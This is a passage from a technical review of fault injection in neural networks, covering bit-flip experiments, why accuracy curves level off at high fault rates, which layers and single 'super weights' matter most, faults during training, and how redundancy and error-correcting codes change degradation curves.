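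The researchers are right that the output still depends on the input, but it no longer depends on anything the network learned. The most "normal" sample is now the one in which every reading is zero. A sensor stuck at its lowest reading makes a sample look more normal, and one stuck at its highest makes it look less normal. The detector could still catch some malfunctions that raise many readings, but only with a suitable threshold.

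Each sample has about 894 readings between 0 and 1, so the zeroed network's score always lies between about −1,269 and −822. If the threshold from the fault-free network is above −822, the damaged detector raises an alarm for every sample, and its SDC rate is 33%. A threshold that high is plausible because training raises the scores of normal samples, and the threshold was high enough to reject more than half of them. If the threshold is below −1,269, the detector never raises an alarm, and its SDC rate is 67%. The researchers do not give the threshold or say whether they recalculated it after injecting faults.

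When every value is zero, any function with f(0) = 0 would give the same result as tanh. Greco measured scale values close to −1 when faults set 50% of the values to zero, but at 100% the scale outputs must all be exactly zero. The network's internal values therefore still changed between 50% and 100%. The SDC rate stayed level, possibly because the detector was already giving the same answer for every sample.

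Random values could produce the same result in a different way. They can make the shift t very large, and Greco found shift outputs far from their normal values at a fault rate of 50%. A large shift moves z far into the tail of the bell curve, so the score drops and the detector raises an alarm whatever the input. Its SDC rate would again be 33%.

Greco compares the distributions of scores at a 50% fault rate with those of the fault-free network and concludes that the input alone still captures the relevant information about malfunctions. The written results do not give the height of either plateau, which would help test this conclusion. A plateau near 33% or 67% would suggest that the detector no longer distinguished between samples, although a partly working detector could have the same SDC rate. Reporting the share of malfunctions caught and the share of false alarms separately would settle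 the question, because a detector that ignores its input raises alarms at the same rate for malfunctions and normal samples.

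## Why damage levels off at high fault rates

A degradation curve can level off because the score has reached the lowest value a broken network can get, because each fault can do only limited harm, or because part of the network still works. These causes can occur together, and each produces a similar flat line, so an engineer needs extra measurements to tell them apart.

### When the score reaches its floor

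Once a network's output no longer depends on its input, further faults leave its accuracy near chance level. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* tested a small digit recognizer and a classifier of small colour photographs with increasing numbers of flipped bits. Accuracy levelled off at 10% in both, which is chance level for ten classes.

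A damaged classifier with chance-level accuracy may be giving the same answer every time rather than answering at random. The final layer adds a bias to each class's score, and flipping the top exponent bit of a bias from 0 to 1 can make it enormous. According to *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025), the network then always predicts that class if the bias is positive and never predicts it if the bias is negative. On a balanced ten-class test, a network that always predicts one class scores 10%, the same as random guessing.

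On an unbalanced test set, accuracy at the floor can look like good performance. Suppose an anomaly detector correctly classifies 80 normal and 20 anomalous samples before fault injection. Faults then damage it so badly that it labels every sample "normal". It still classifies the 80 normal samples correctly but gets the 20 anomalous ones wrong, so its SDC rate levels off at 20% and its accuracy at 80%, even though it no longer detects any anomalies.

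The SDC rate can fall as the damage grows. If faults make the detector guess at random, its SDC rate is about 50%. If more faults then make it output "normal" every time, the rate drops to 20%, which looks like a recovery.

As with the satellite detector, counting caught anomalies and false alarms separately would reveal the problem. A more general test is to shuffle the correct labels among the samples and score the same answers again. If the score doesn't change, the plateau is at the floor. The stuck detector scores 80% both times, while a perfect detector drops from 100% to about 68% because some of the labels no longer match its answers.

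### A saturation point in a digit recognizer

In *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025) use "saturation point" for the fault rate beyond which accuracy stops changing. They studied a version of LeNet, a small network that recognizes digits. It has two convolutional layers, three fully connected layers (in which every output depends on every input), and 80,680 weights stored as 16-bit fixed-point numbers. At each bit error rate, they injected faults 100 times and tested the network on 10,000 images each time. Without faults, the network classified about 98.9% of images correctly.

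For 16-bit weights, the earlier formula for the share of values hit becomes 1 − (1 − p)^16, where p is the bit error rate. This gives about 15% at a rate of 0.01 and 81% at 0.1. Damaging more than five times as many weights made no measurable difference to median accuracy, which was 9.94% at the lower rate and 9.97% at the higher one. Raji and colleagues conclude that the network was guessing at random. Accuracy had already fallen to chance level at a rate of 0.001, when only 1.6% of the weights had a flipped bit.

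The network may have given the same answer for every image instead of guessing. When faults affected only the fully connected layers at a rate of 0.001, median accuracy was 9.58%. The standard test set for this task has 10,000 images, and 958 of them are sixes, so a network that always answered "six" would score exactly 9.58%. The match could be a coincidence, but counting how often the network gave each answer would settle the question.

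Once accuracy has fallen to chance, corrupting a larger share of the layers also cannot lower it further. At a bit error rate of 0.01, accuracy was about 10% whether faults affected the two convolutional layers, the three fully connected layers or all five. Corrupting the convolutional layers alone was enough to bring the network to chance, even though they hold less than 1% of the weights. At a rate of 0.0001, by contrast, accuracy was 98.9% with faults in the convolutional layers and 22.3% with faults in the fully connected ones.

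#### Setting damaged weights to zero

Raji and colleagues then protected the weights with an error-correcting code that repairs one flipped bit per weight and detects two. Their own method adds a step, which sets a weight to zero when the code detects an error it can't repair. They also ran tests that allowed at most two flips in any weight. The median accuracies with faults in all layers were:

| Bit error rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
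|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights with a flipped bit, no limit on flips | 0.16% | 1.6% | 15% | 81% |
| Accuracy without protection | 23.3% | 9.8% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| Error correction only | 98.3% | 66.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Correction and zeroing | 98.9% | 98.9% | 14.0% | about 10% |
| Correction and zeroing, at most two flips per weight | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 30.9% |

The published accuracy for correction and zeroing at a fault rate of 0.1 is 0.992, probably a misprint for 0.0992. An accuracy of 0.992 would be higher than the fault-free accuracy, and faults in only the convolutional or only the fully connected layers left accuracy at about 10%.

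The study's abstract reports an improvement of more than 300% over error correction alone at a rate of 0.1. This appears to compare accuracies of 30.9% and 10.0%, so the method's accuracy was about three times as high. The improvement applies only when no weight has more than two flips. Without that limit, the method left the network at chance accuracy.

The values between chance and full accuracy may also be too high, because the published sampling procedure favours good trials. It always records a new score that is at least as high as the last recorded one. It records a lower score with a probability equal to that score divided by the last one, and otherwise records the last score again. If half of all fault patterns gave 90% accuracy and half gave 10%, about nine in ten recorded scores would be 90%. This doesn't affect the chance-level results, since nearly all trials there score about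 the same.

### When each fault can do only limited harm

In the LeNet results, accuracy depended heavily on the size of each fault. At a bit error rate of 0.001, only about ten of the 80,680 weights have two or more flipped bits. Leaving those weights wrong reduced accuracy to 66.5%, while setting them to zero kept it at 98.9%.

At a rate of 0.01, about 840 weights have exactly two flips, and zeroing them lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Without the limit on flips, about 40 more weights have exactly three. The code can't distinguish three flips from one, so it changes another bit and leaves the weight wrong. Accuracy then fell to 14.0%, so these 40 or so wrong weights did far more harm than the 840 zeroed ones.

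Damage can also level off because new faults land on values that are already wrong. Setting a weight to zero twice has the same effect as doing it once. Raising the bit error rate in LeNet from 0.01 to 0.1 produces ten times as many flips but only about 5.5 times as many damaged weights. In a language model tested by Huang and colleagues, flipping a second bit in the same weight added little damage, with an average score on 13 tests of 63.97 after one flip and 61.92 after two. They did not test more than two flips in the same weight.

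#### What limits the size of an error

Some parts of a network keep values within a fixed range. Tanh outputs stay between −1 and 1, so a fault in the input can change the output by at most 2. Normalization also limits the faulty value, which in the earlier example with 4,096 values comes out as 64 whether the fault produces a million or a billion. The fault is still harmful because normalization shrinks the other values almost to zero.

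Designers can also add limits by clipping, which replaces any value outside a chosen range with the nearest value inside it. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) presents Ranger, which records the range of a network's activations and then restricts later values to that range. Restricting only the outputs of activation functions such as ReLU was not enough to stop critical faults, so Ranger also restricts values in selected other layers.

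Fixed-point and integer formats limit how far a bit flip can move a weight. *SANAI* notes that flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit integer moves the weight by 128 steps, or half its range.

An 8-bit classifier may still use 32-bit numbers for its running totals. In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets*, the simulated chip converts each total x back to 8 bits with the formula

output = s × clamp(round(x/s), −128, 127)

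where s is the size of one step and clamp replaces any number outside the given limits with the nearest limit. A fault that makes x enormous therefore produces an output of 127 steps at most. The researchers attribute the greater sensitivity of the 32-bit modules, mentioned earlier, to their unused high bits. A flip in one of those bits causes an error much larger than the data.

Floating-point numbers also have a limit, but it is too large to protect a network. The largest finite 32-bit value is about 3.4 × 10^38, and a result beyond that becomes infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity, or multiplying it by zero, gives NaN. Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so one bad value can spread until every output score is undefined. A program that picks the highest of ten undefined scores may return the same class every time, which leaves accuracy at its floor.

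Researchers treat these failures differently, which can change the height of a plateau. Greco counted any output with infinity or NaN as a 100% SDC rate. *MoRS* (2021), which models faults in low-voltage memory, replaced infinite or NaN weights with zero or one before running the network. This limits the harm each fault can do, so the same network could seem much more robust. The fixed-point formats in *MoRS* needed no replacement because they can't represent infinity or NaN. The largest value in the widest format was 15.

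#### Testing for limited harm

Faults can ruin a network even when the number format limits how much each fault can change a weight. LeNet with fixed-point weights and BinaryBERT with one-bit weights both fell to chance level. An engineer can check whether such a limit explains a plateau by measuring the error inside the network as well as the final score.

The relative error used by Huang, Xue and colleagues can help show whether damage has stopped growing or accuracy has only reached its floor. If relative error keeps rising while accuracy stays flat, accuracy has probably reached its floor. If relative error also levels off, the damage has stopped growing. When small errors are independent, their squares add, so ten times as many faults should raise the relative error by a factor of about √10, or 3.2. A smaller rise suggests that limits on values or repeated faults in the same places are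 slowing its growth.

The height at which the relative error levels off depends on what the corrupted layer outputs. If the output is all zeros, the error is as large as the correct values, so the relative error is 1. If the output consists of unrelated values of the same typical size, centred on zero, the variances of the correct and wrong values add, so the relative error is √2, or about 1.4. A plateau at either height can mean that the layer has lost all the information it normally passes on.

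The engineer can also hold the fault rate constant and make each fault larger. If clipping causes the plateau, larger faults should not change its level, but removing the clipping should make performance worse.

### When part of the network still works

If performance levels off above chance, the network's answers still depend on the input in at least some trials. This can happen when an experimenter corrupts a fixed set of layers and keeps raising the fault rate within them. Once those layers contribute nothing useful, more faults in them can't remove what the intact layers contribute.

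Residual connections make damage more likely to level off, because the signal can bypass a layer that faults have silenced. Performance should then settle at the score of the same network with that layer removed. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers from language models or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, and those with more layers were more robust. Performance could therefore level off at a high score when faults silence a single layer. It could level off lower when faults produce random values, because these add errors to the signal that bypasses the layer.

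The signal that gets through may also be of little use, as in the Real NVP detector when all its weights and biases are zero.

Intact layers help only if a useful signal reaches them. *SANAI* tested ResNet-18, an image classifier with residual connections, with faults only in the layers chosen for protection. These layers were the most fragile and held about 10% of the weights. Without protection, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 87.5% at a bit error rate of 1%, to 52.5% at 3% and to 20.4% at 6%. At 12%, accuracy was 10.0%, which is chance level, although about 90% of the weights were intact.

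To test whether the corrupted layers still function, an engineer can replace their entire output with zeros or unrelated values, whichever matches the type of fault. If the score stays at the plateau, those layers had already stopped contributing. The engineer can then damage the route that seems to carry the remaining signal. If performance drops further, that route mattered.

#### What a plateau above chance can mean

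The right baseline for accuracy at the plateau is the best score a network could get by always giving the same answer. For the anomaly detector with 80 normal samples out of 100, always answering "normal" would score 80%. A plateau at 80% accuracy is therefore no evidence that the network still works, even though random guessing would score only 50%.

An average accuracy above chance can also include trials in which the network fails completely. In the earlier example, a ten-layer network has 90% accuracy, and corrupting its one critical layer lowers this to 10%. If each trial corrupts three random layers, 30% of the trials include the critical layer. As the fault rate within the layers rises, accuracy falls to 10% in those trials and stays at 90% in the others, so the average levels off at 66%. The plateau therefore shows only how often the faults miss the critical layer.

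When accuracy levels off above chance in every trial, the plateau shows how much performance remains under that type of fault. A plateau at chance level doesn't show how well the network tolerated lower fault rates. Two networks may both score 10% at a bit error rate of 0.01, even if one failed at 0.001 and the other at 0.000001. An engineer has to compare them at lower fault rates, where their scores still differ.

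One LeNet result, an accuracy of 30.9%, lies between full accuracy and chance. It came from zeroing with at most two flips per weight and a bit error rate of 0.1. If the simulation ignored any extra flips, about 49% of the weights had two flips and became zero, so the network kept some of its function without nearly half of its weights. But this is a single point on a steep drop from 98.7%, so it does not show that the damage had levelled off there.

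### When loss keeps rising after accuracy stops falling

Suppose a damaged model answers questions with four options, and its preferred answer is right 25% of the time. It gives that answer most of the probability and splits the rest equally among the other three. More faults make it more confident without changing how often it is right:

| Probability of the preferred answer | Accuracy | Loss | Perplexity |
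|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 1.44 | 4.2 |
| 97% | 25% | 3.46 | 32 |
| 99.97% | 25% | 6.91 | 1,000 |

In the second row, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.97 on a quarter of the questions and 0.01 on the rest, so the loss is −0.25 ln 0.97 − 0.75 ln 0.01, or 3.46. A model that gave every option 25% would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

*SANAI* reports this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. The test flipped bits in layers that held about 40% of the weights:

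| Bit error rate | Perplexity on ordinary text | Loss | Accuracy on two four-option tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.72 | 2.0 | 77.9% and 96.4% |
| 1% | 3,900 | 8.3 | 24–26% |
| 3% | 27,000 | 10.2 | 24–26% |
| 6% | 66,000 | 11.1 | 24–26% |
| 8% | 410,000 | 12.9 | not tested |

Accuracy had already fallen to chance at the lowest nonzero bit error rate, but perplexity grew about 17-fold as the rate rose from 1% to 6%. The model chooses among roughly 152,000 word fragments, so guessing evenly would give a perplexity of about 152,000. At 8%, the model did worse than even guessing because it gave too much probability to wrong fragments.

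A rising loss therefore doesn't prove that a model is losing more useful information. To check, an engineer can multiply all the output scores by the single positive constant that minimizes the loss, which corrects excess confidence without changing the order of the answers. If the loss is still no lower than that of an even guess, the scores probably contain little or no usable information, and the earlier rise came from misplaced confidence.

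Damage can also appear to level off because researchers cap the perplexity they report. *SANAI* caps it at one million, and several smaller models stay at that value from a bit error rate of 1% to 8%, so their flat curves can't show whether the damage continued to grow. Even below the cap, perplexity does not always rise steadily with the bit error rate. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 82,000 at 3%, 31,000 at 6% and 67,000 at 8%.

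A model whose accuracy has leveled off at chance on one task can still perform usefully on another. In the layer-removal tests by Gromov and colleagues, the largest Llama-2 model's MMLU accuracy leveled off at chance well before 80% of its layers were gone. With 80% removed, and after brief retraining, the model still predicted ordinary text much better than random guessing.

Perplexity can also stay low while accuracy on a task collapses. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) compares ways of choosing which 25% of a Llama model's layers to remove. A method that aimed to keep perplexity low removed middle layers that mattered little for perplexity but were needed for WinoGrande, a two-option test of common sense. The model then scored 54.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When two other methods removed deeper layers, it scored 71.1% and 69.7%.

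## Finding the layers that matter most

An engineer who can protect only part of a network has to choose which layers to protect. Most studies corrupt one layer, leave the rest clean and measure how far performance drops. The reverse test protects one layer, corrupts all the others and measures how much performance recovers. The two tests can rank the same layers in opposite orders, and the rankings also change with the network and the type of fault.

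### Corrupting one layer and protecting one layer

Suppose a classifier has three layers with residual connections, and faults disable any layer they hit. Layers A and B do the same job, so the network needs only one of them, while layer C does a smaller job that no other layer does. Guessing scores 10%. Having at least one of A and B working adds 60 percentage points, and having C working adds 20, so the intact network scores 90%.

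| Layer | Accuracy if only this layer is corrupted | Points lost | Accuracy if only this layer is protected | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 | 70% | 60 |
| B | 90% | 0 | 70% | 60 |
| C | 70% | 20 | 30% | 20 |

Corrupting one layer at a time ranks layer C first and makes A and B look unnecessary, while protecting one layer at a time ranks A and B above C. But protecting A and B together gives only 70%, compared with 90% for A and C.

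Layers that depend on each other produce the opposite pattern. If the network needs both A and B, corrupting either one ruins the output, and protecting only one doesn't help because the other is still corrupt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes both cases for activation patching, a related technique that copies activations between a clean run and a corrupted one. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) works out the redundant case mathematically. If several components each carry enough signal to change a decision, inserting any one of them changes it, but removing only one does not.

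Corrupting one layer at a time is the right test for a chip on which faults are rare and usually strike a single layer, while protecting one layer at a time is better when faults strike everywhere at once. The two tests give the same result when the damage from each layer is small and adds up, because protecting a layer then removes the same loss that corrupting it alone would cause.

At high fault rates, protecting a single layer may produce no visible improvement. Suppose faults in each of ten layers have a 50% chance of ruining the network. The network survives about 0.1% of trials with all ten layers corrupted, and about 0.2% with one layer protected. An engineer would need thousands of trials to detect that difference. Protecting several layers together, as in the 56-way test of VGGNet-11, makes the gain easier to detect.

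### How much layers differ within one network

In 2018, Reagen and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights of one layer at a time in their six networks. For each layer, they recorded the highest bit error rate that did not measurably increase the network's errors, and the rates at which those errors rose by 1%, 5% and 10%. In the deepest networks, they grouped similar neighbouring layers into blocks and treated each block as one layer.

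Fault tolerance differed by up to 2,781 times between parts of a single network. This largest difference was in CF-VGG, a 12-layer classifier of small colour photographs, between its fourth block and its first fully connected layer, which was almost certainly the more tolerant of the two. The largest difference between networks, up to about 100,000 times, was between that same fully connected layer and a block of VGG16, the least tolerant network overall.

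Size explains part of the gap within CF-VGG, which has 7.6 million convolutional weights and 270,000 fully connected ones. If the first fully connected layer holds nearly all of the 270,000, size accounts for a factor of at most about 30, and other causes account for the remaining factor of about 100. The figure of 2,781 is also less precise than it looks, because each layer's limit depends on how small an increase in errors the tests could detect.

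Reagen and colleagues report that performance fell more gradually in fully connected and recurrent layers than in convolutional ones. A gradual fall lets a chip designer save power by allowing the fault rate to rise slightly past the point where performance starts to drop, while losing little accuracy. But layer type alone does not determine how steep the fall is. The blocks of VGG16 had the most gradual falls of all and those of ResNet50 the steepest, though both networks consist mainly of convolutional layers.

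Raji and colleagues found that faults at a low rate did far more harm in LeNet's fully connected layers. This seems to contradict the contrast, but those layers held nearly all the weights and so received nearly all the faults.

### Early layers and late layers in image classifiers

In *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow*, Beyer, Morozov and colleagues (2020) injected the same number of faults into every layer. They flipped one random bit in one random value of a layer's output, compared the network's answers with its fault-free ones, and repeated this 100 times for each layer. They tested VGG16 and the similar but deeper VGG19 on 5,000 photographs.

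In both networks, early layers tended to be more critical than later ones. The first max-pooling layers were the most critical, and the convolutional layers became less critical from one block to the next. This agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than it seems because, according to Beyer and colleagues, both networks started training with the same weights in their first four convolutional layers and last three fully connected layers.

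The same researchers also tested a small 12-layer network of their own that recognizes traffic signs. There, the last layer was the most critical.

A fault in an early layer can spread through more of the network than a fault in a late one. In VGG16, the second layer has 64 channels and computes each value from a 3 × 3 patch of the first layer's output, so one wrong value from the first layer can reach 9 × 64, or 576, values in the second. After another layer of the same kind, it could reach 25 × 64, or 1,600, values. A wrong value in the final layer's output affects only one class's score.

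Late faults have fewer chances of being masked. An early error passes through many ReLU and pooling steps, any of which may remove it, while the only step after an error in the final scores is picking the highest one. The traffic-sign network outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each of 43 signs. If the chip stores these scores in 32-bit floating point, flipping the top exponent bit of any wrong sign's score raises it to at least 2, which always changes the answer. Flipping a random bit in a random score does this about 3% of the time (1/32 × 42/43).

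Which effect is stronger depends on the network. Early faults did more harm in VGG16 and VGG19, possibly in part because these networks lack the normalization layers that shrink early errors in AlexNet and CaffeNet. But NiN also lacks them, and its layers were about equally sensitive to faults.

#### Opposite results from two versions of LeNet

The type of fault can also reverse the ranking of layers. In *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) fixed single bits of weights at 0 or 1 in a digit recognizer similar to LeNet, with 9,000 to 9,600 faults per layer. They called a fault unsafe if it changed the top answer or moved the network's confidence in it by more than 5%. The share of unsafe faults was about 50% higher in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected ones.

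Malik, Suvizi and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated Integrity Replica*, found the reverse in another version of LeNet. They flipped bits in the results of individual multiply-and-add steps while the network ran. The convolutional layers generally masked these faults, while faults in the fully connected layers were more likely to change the answer.

Weight reuse probably explains much of the difference. A convolutional layer applies each weight at many positions in the image, so on a 28 × 28 image one stuck bit in a weight can cause hundreds of errors, while a fully connected layer uses each weight only once. Reuse doesn't put convolutional layers at a disadvantage when the fault is a wrong result from a single multiply-and-add step, because that affects only one output in either type of layer. The networks also differed in training images and number formats, so reuse may not be the whole explanation.

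Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues tested a second network, which finds objects in photographs, and only its first layer stood out as more vulnerable. They used seven photographs, and much of the first layer's vulnerability came from one crowded picture of horses. Their 1% margin of error covers the random choice of faults but not the choice of photographs, so the ranking of layers might have been different with seven others.

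### Layers in language models

*GoldenTransformer* is a fault-injection tool for Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Its first demonstration added random noise to the weights of DistilBERT, a small model used here to judge whether film reviews are positive. The test corrupted 5% or 10% of the weights in one layer at a time. It used 30 random seeds per layer and 50 reviews from IMDB, a film website. Accuracy fell significantly for all ten layers tested. At 5%, corrupting layer 1 produced the lowest average accuracy and the widest spread between trials.

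The count of ten layers is a problem because the standard DistilBERT has only six. Faults aimed at a layer that doesn't exist should do nothing, yet all ten tests lowered accuracy. The published example code sets a layer number for one kind of fault but not for weight corruption, so the noise may have spread beyond the intended layer. If it did, the results can't rank the layers.

The test also uses only 50 reviews, so each one counts for 2 percentage points. At an accuracy of about 90%, the choice of reviews alone gives a standard error of about 4 points. Averaging over 30 seeds reduces the variation from where the noise falls, but not from which reviews are in the test.

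The second demonstration, the GPT-2 mantissa flips mentioned earlier, also used 30 seeds per layer and scored the model on 100 short lines of text. Perplexity rose significantly only when the flips were in layer 7, but ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The paper's conclusion describes the GPT-2 test as showing no significant impact.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* used a larger sample of 5,000 single faults per model. In Llama 3.2 models, the first layer became much more sensitive as the models grew, while later layers tended to be more robust. Vulnerable layers were more widely spread in GPT-2-large than in the smaller GPT-2. The output step, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each word fragment, was also among the more vulnerable components.

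Huang and colleagues found that early and middle layers partly correct errors. Activation functions and residual connections bring corrupted values back towards their normal range before they spread further. They also found that steps which reduce the number of values in the internal state amplify errors. A layer's vulnerability therefore depends on both its position and which of its calculations the fault hits.

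### Faults that strike during training

During training, a fault can also change how the network learns, so its damage may last after the wrong value is gone. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and NanoChat-GPT-124M. They separately corrupted each component of one layer in each model. At 1% of training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values. They recorded the largest rise in loss during training and the rise that remained at the end, and compared both with the differences between fault-free runs.

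Faults in the attention step's queries and keys did the most lasting damage, though they raised the loss only slightly at first. Queries and keys are numbers the model compares to decide how much each word should draw on the others. It then mixes other numbers, called values, in those proportions. Faults in values, or in the ordinary network that follows attention, caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded with further training.

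Xia and colleagues trace this to softmax, which limits how much wrong queries and keys can change the numbers passed on. The loss therefore barely changes, but the model has used information from the wrong words, and training adjusts its weights accordingly. These components would rank among the safest on a chart of immediate damage.

To check the pattern, the researchers changed one setting at a time in SmolLM2-135M:

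- They injected faults at 0.1% of training steps instead of 1%.
- They moved the faults from layer 20 to layer 10.
- They corrupted 1% of each component's values instead of a fixed 100,000.

Faults in queries and keys left lasting damage in every case. The most informative test corrupts 1% of each component, because a fixed count corrupts a larger share of small components. The checks cover only two layers of one small model and compare components within a layer, so they do not show whether early or late layers matter more during training.

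Faults can also occur in the backward pass, which computes the gradients used to adjust each weight during training. A gradient measures how the loss would change if a value changed. The affected component mattered much less for gradient faults, most of which did similar amounts of damage.

The same study shows corruption and protection tests disagreeing in practice. Xia and colleagues trained two larger models, including Llama 3.2-1B, with faults in both passes and different protections. With ten values corrupted each time, the final loss of the Llama model was higher than normal by:

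| Protection | Rise in final loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 |
| Recomputing queries and keys | 0.0169 |
| Monitoring the size of residual values | 0.0144 |
| Rescaling gradients so that flips enlarge them less often | 0.0003 |
| All three | about zero |

Among faults in the forward pass, those in queries and keys had caused the most lasting damage. Protecting only queries and keys did almost nothing to help training, however, because faults in gradients caused most of the harm. The monitoring result partly reflects a weak detector, which caught only 17 of 48 such faults in a separate test of this model.

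### Single weights that a model depends on

A layer can also be critical because of one weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found single weights whose removal makes a language model produce gibberish, and named them super weights. They tested Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, by setting some of them to zero:

| Change to Llama-7B | Average score on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
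|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| The super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The super weight set to zero, its main effect restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Without the super weight, the model still scored 39.6% on ARC-Easy, where guessing gives 25%, so Yu and colleagues overstate slightly when they describe its accuracy as no better than guessing. But on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

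The super weight in Llama-7B is in layer 2, in the down projection, which narrows the model's internal state after an earlier step has widened it. This unusually large weight multiplies an unusually large input, and the product dominates one output value. Residual connections then carry this enormous activation through every later layer at the same size. Setting the weight to zero shrinks the activation by 75%.

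Restoring only this activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways. Without the weight, the model gives too much probability to punctuation and common words such as "the". *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes a similar process in Qwen3-4B, another language model, where one layer creates an enormous activation and later layers pass it on. Such a layer can matter a great deal because every later layer receives its output.

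#### Later tests of super weights

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on ten models. For five of the models, they set super weights at published positions to zero, and perplexity rose by a factor of hundreds or more each time. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951, and its ARC-Easy score fell from 60.6% to 27.0%. The larger OLMo-7B's score fell less, from 73.3% to 60.5%, but they had removed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for it.

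In the other five models, removing the two largest weights had no measurable effect. This shows that a very large weight can be unimportant, but these models may still have super weights elsewhere. Subramanian and colleagues chose the weights by size, whereas the original method looks for sudden spikes in the down projection's inputs and outputs. Their test therefore does not establish their conclusion that super weights are not universal.

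*Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, reports that a small trained patch to one row of weights recovered about 93% of the performance OLMo-1B had lost, without recreating the original weight. If this informal result holds up, the model needs what the weight does, but retraining can supply it in another way. Importance is similarly concentrated in mixture-of-experts models, which send each word fragment through only a few of many small networks called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small number of experts that are pivotal to these models.

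#### Why random faults can miss a super weight

If an experimenter sets a random 1% of a layer's weights to zero, each trial has a 1% chance of hitting a given super weight. The chance that 30 trials all miss it is 74%, and the layer then looks ordinary. At a rate of 10%, that chance falls to 4%. The layer can therefore move up the ranking as the within-layer fault rate rises, because more trials hit the same weight.

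Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by various factors and found that modest increases slightly improved accuracy. A flipped mantissa bit that makes a super weight a little larger is therefore probably harmless, but an exponent flip that shrinks it almost to zero should do about as much damage as removing it.

### Whether position predicts importance

These results contradict any general rule that early layers matter most, or that late ones do. In the same study, VGG16 and the traffic-sign network showed opposite patterns under the same kind of fault. The two versions of LeNet also showed opposite patterns, but under different faults. The satellite detector doesn't clearly support either rule because the order of its layers is uncertain.

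The closest thing to a rule is that super weights occur in early layers. Yu and colleagues write that they always do, but of the 21 they list, 18 are in layers numbered 1 to 4 and the other three are in layers 7, 10 and 24. The one in layer 24 is in OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers. Subramanian and colleagues looked for the weights in OLMo-1B that produced the largest activation spikes. Nine did so in all 1,000 text samples, and they were spread over layers 1 to 12 of the model's 16.

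*RAPID-DNN* (2026) also corrupted one layer at a time and found that the position of the most vulnerable layers varied between networks. It attributes this to each network's structure and the calculations in each layer, not to depth alone. However, it ranks layers by their average loss of accuracy across all the fault types it tested, so a layer that is fragile under only one type could rank too low.

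The first and last layers are still sensible places to start testing, since one or the other stood out in several of these networks. But testing only those layers would be risky. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues argue that engineers must analyse each network separately, and that even updating a network's weights could change the results.

Chance can also create a ranking where none exists. Suppose corrupting any one of a network's 32 layers lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. On average, the worst-looking layer will show a loss of about 9 points and the best-looking one about 1. Before protecting the layers at the top of a ranking, an engineer should test them again with new random faults and new inputs. If the original gap came from chance, most of it will disappear.

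## What the curves show about redundancy and protection

The average performance curve is not enough to tell whether a network has redundancy, in which healthy parts make up for damaged ones. Average performance can decline slowly even when a network has no backup for its only useful part, while a network with very good backup can hold steady and then fail abruptly.

### Unused capacity, copies and codes

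Some of a network's spare capacity may be neurons or weights that contribute nothing to the output. Faults in these parts are harmless, but the parts can't replace a useful one that fails. If a network has one essential neuron and 99 unused ones, the unused neurons don't change the chance that the essential one fails at a given fault rate. They only make the network look 100 times more tolerant on a plot that counts faults, because 99 of every 100 faults hit unused neurons.

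Repeated copies do provide backup. Suppose three neurons compute the same value, each fails with probability q, and a fault-free vote picks the majority. The vote is wrong only if at least two copies fail, which happens with probability

3q² − 2q³

A distributed code spreads information over many parts so that a decoder can use the healthy ones to detect an error in the others. For example, the remainders after division by 3 and 5 identify any whole number from 0 to 14, and the remainder after division by 7 adds a check. The number 8 is then stored as 2, 3, 1. If a fault changes the 3 to a 4, the smallest number with those remainders is 29, which is outside the allowed range, so the decoder detects the error. With more remainders, it can also correct it.

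The table compares the three designs, whose parts could be weights, neurons or whole layers. The last column assumes an ideal code that works as long as no more than 20 of its 100 parts fail.

| Chance that each part fails | One essential part, 99 unused | Three copies and a vote | 100-part code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.03% | almost none |
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | almost none |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
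| 20% | 20% | 10% | 44% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | almost 100% |

With unused capacity, failures rise in proportion to the fault rate from the start. With copies, the curve starts flat, even on a linear axis. The code's curve stays flat the longest and then drops the most steeply, so of these designs it is the most effective at low fault rates but looks the most brittle at high ones.

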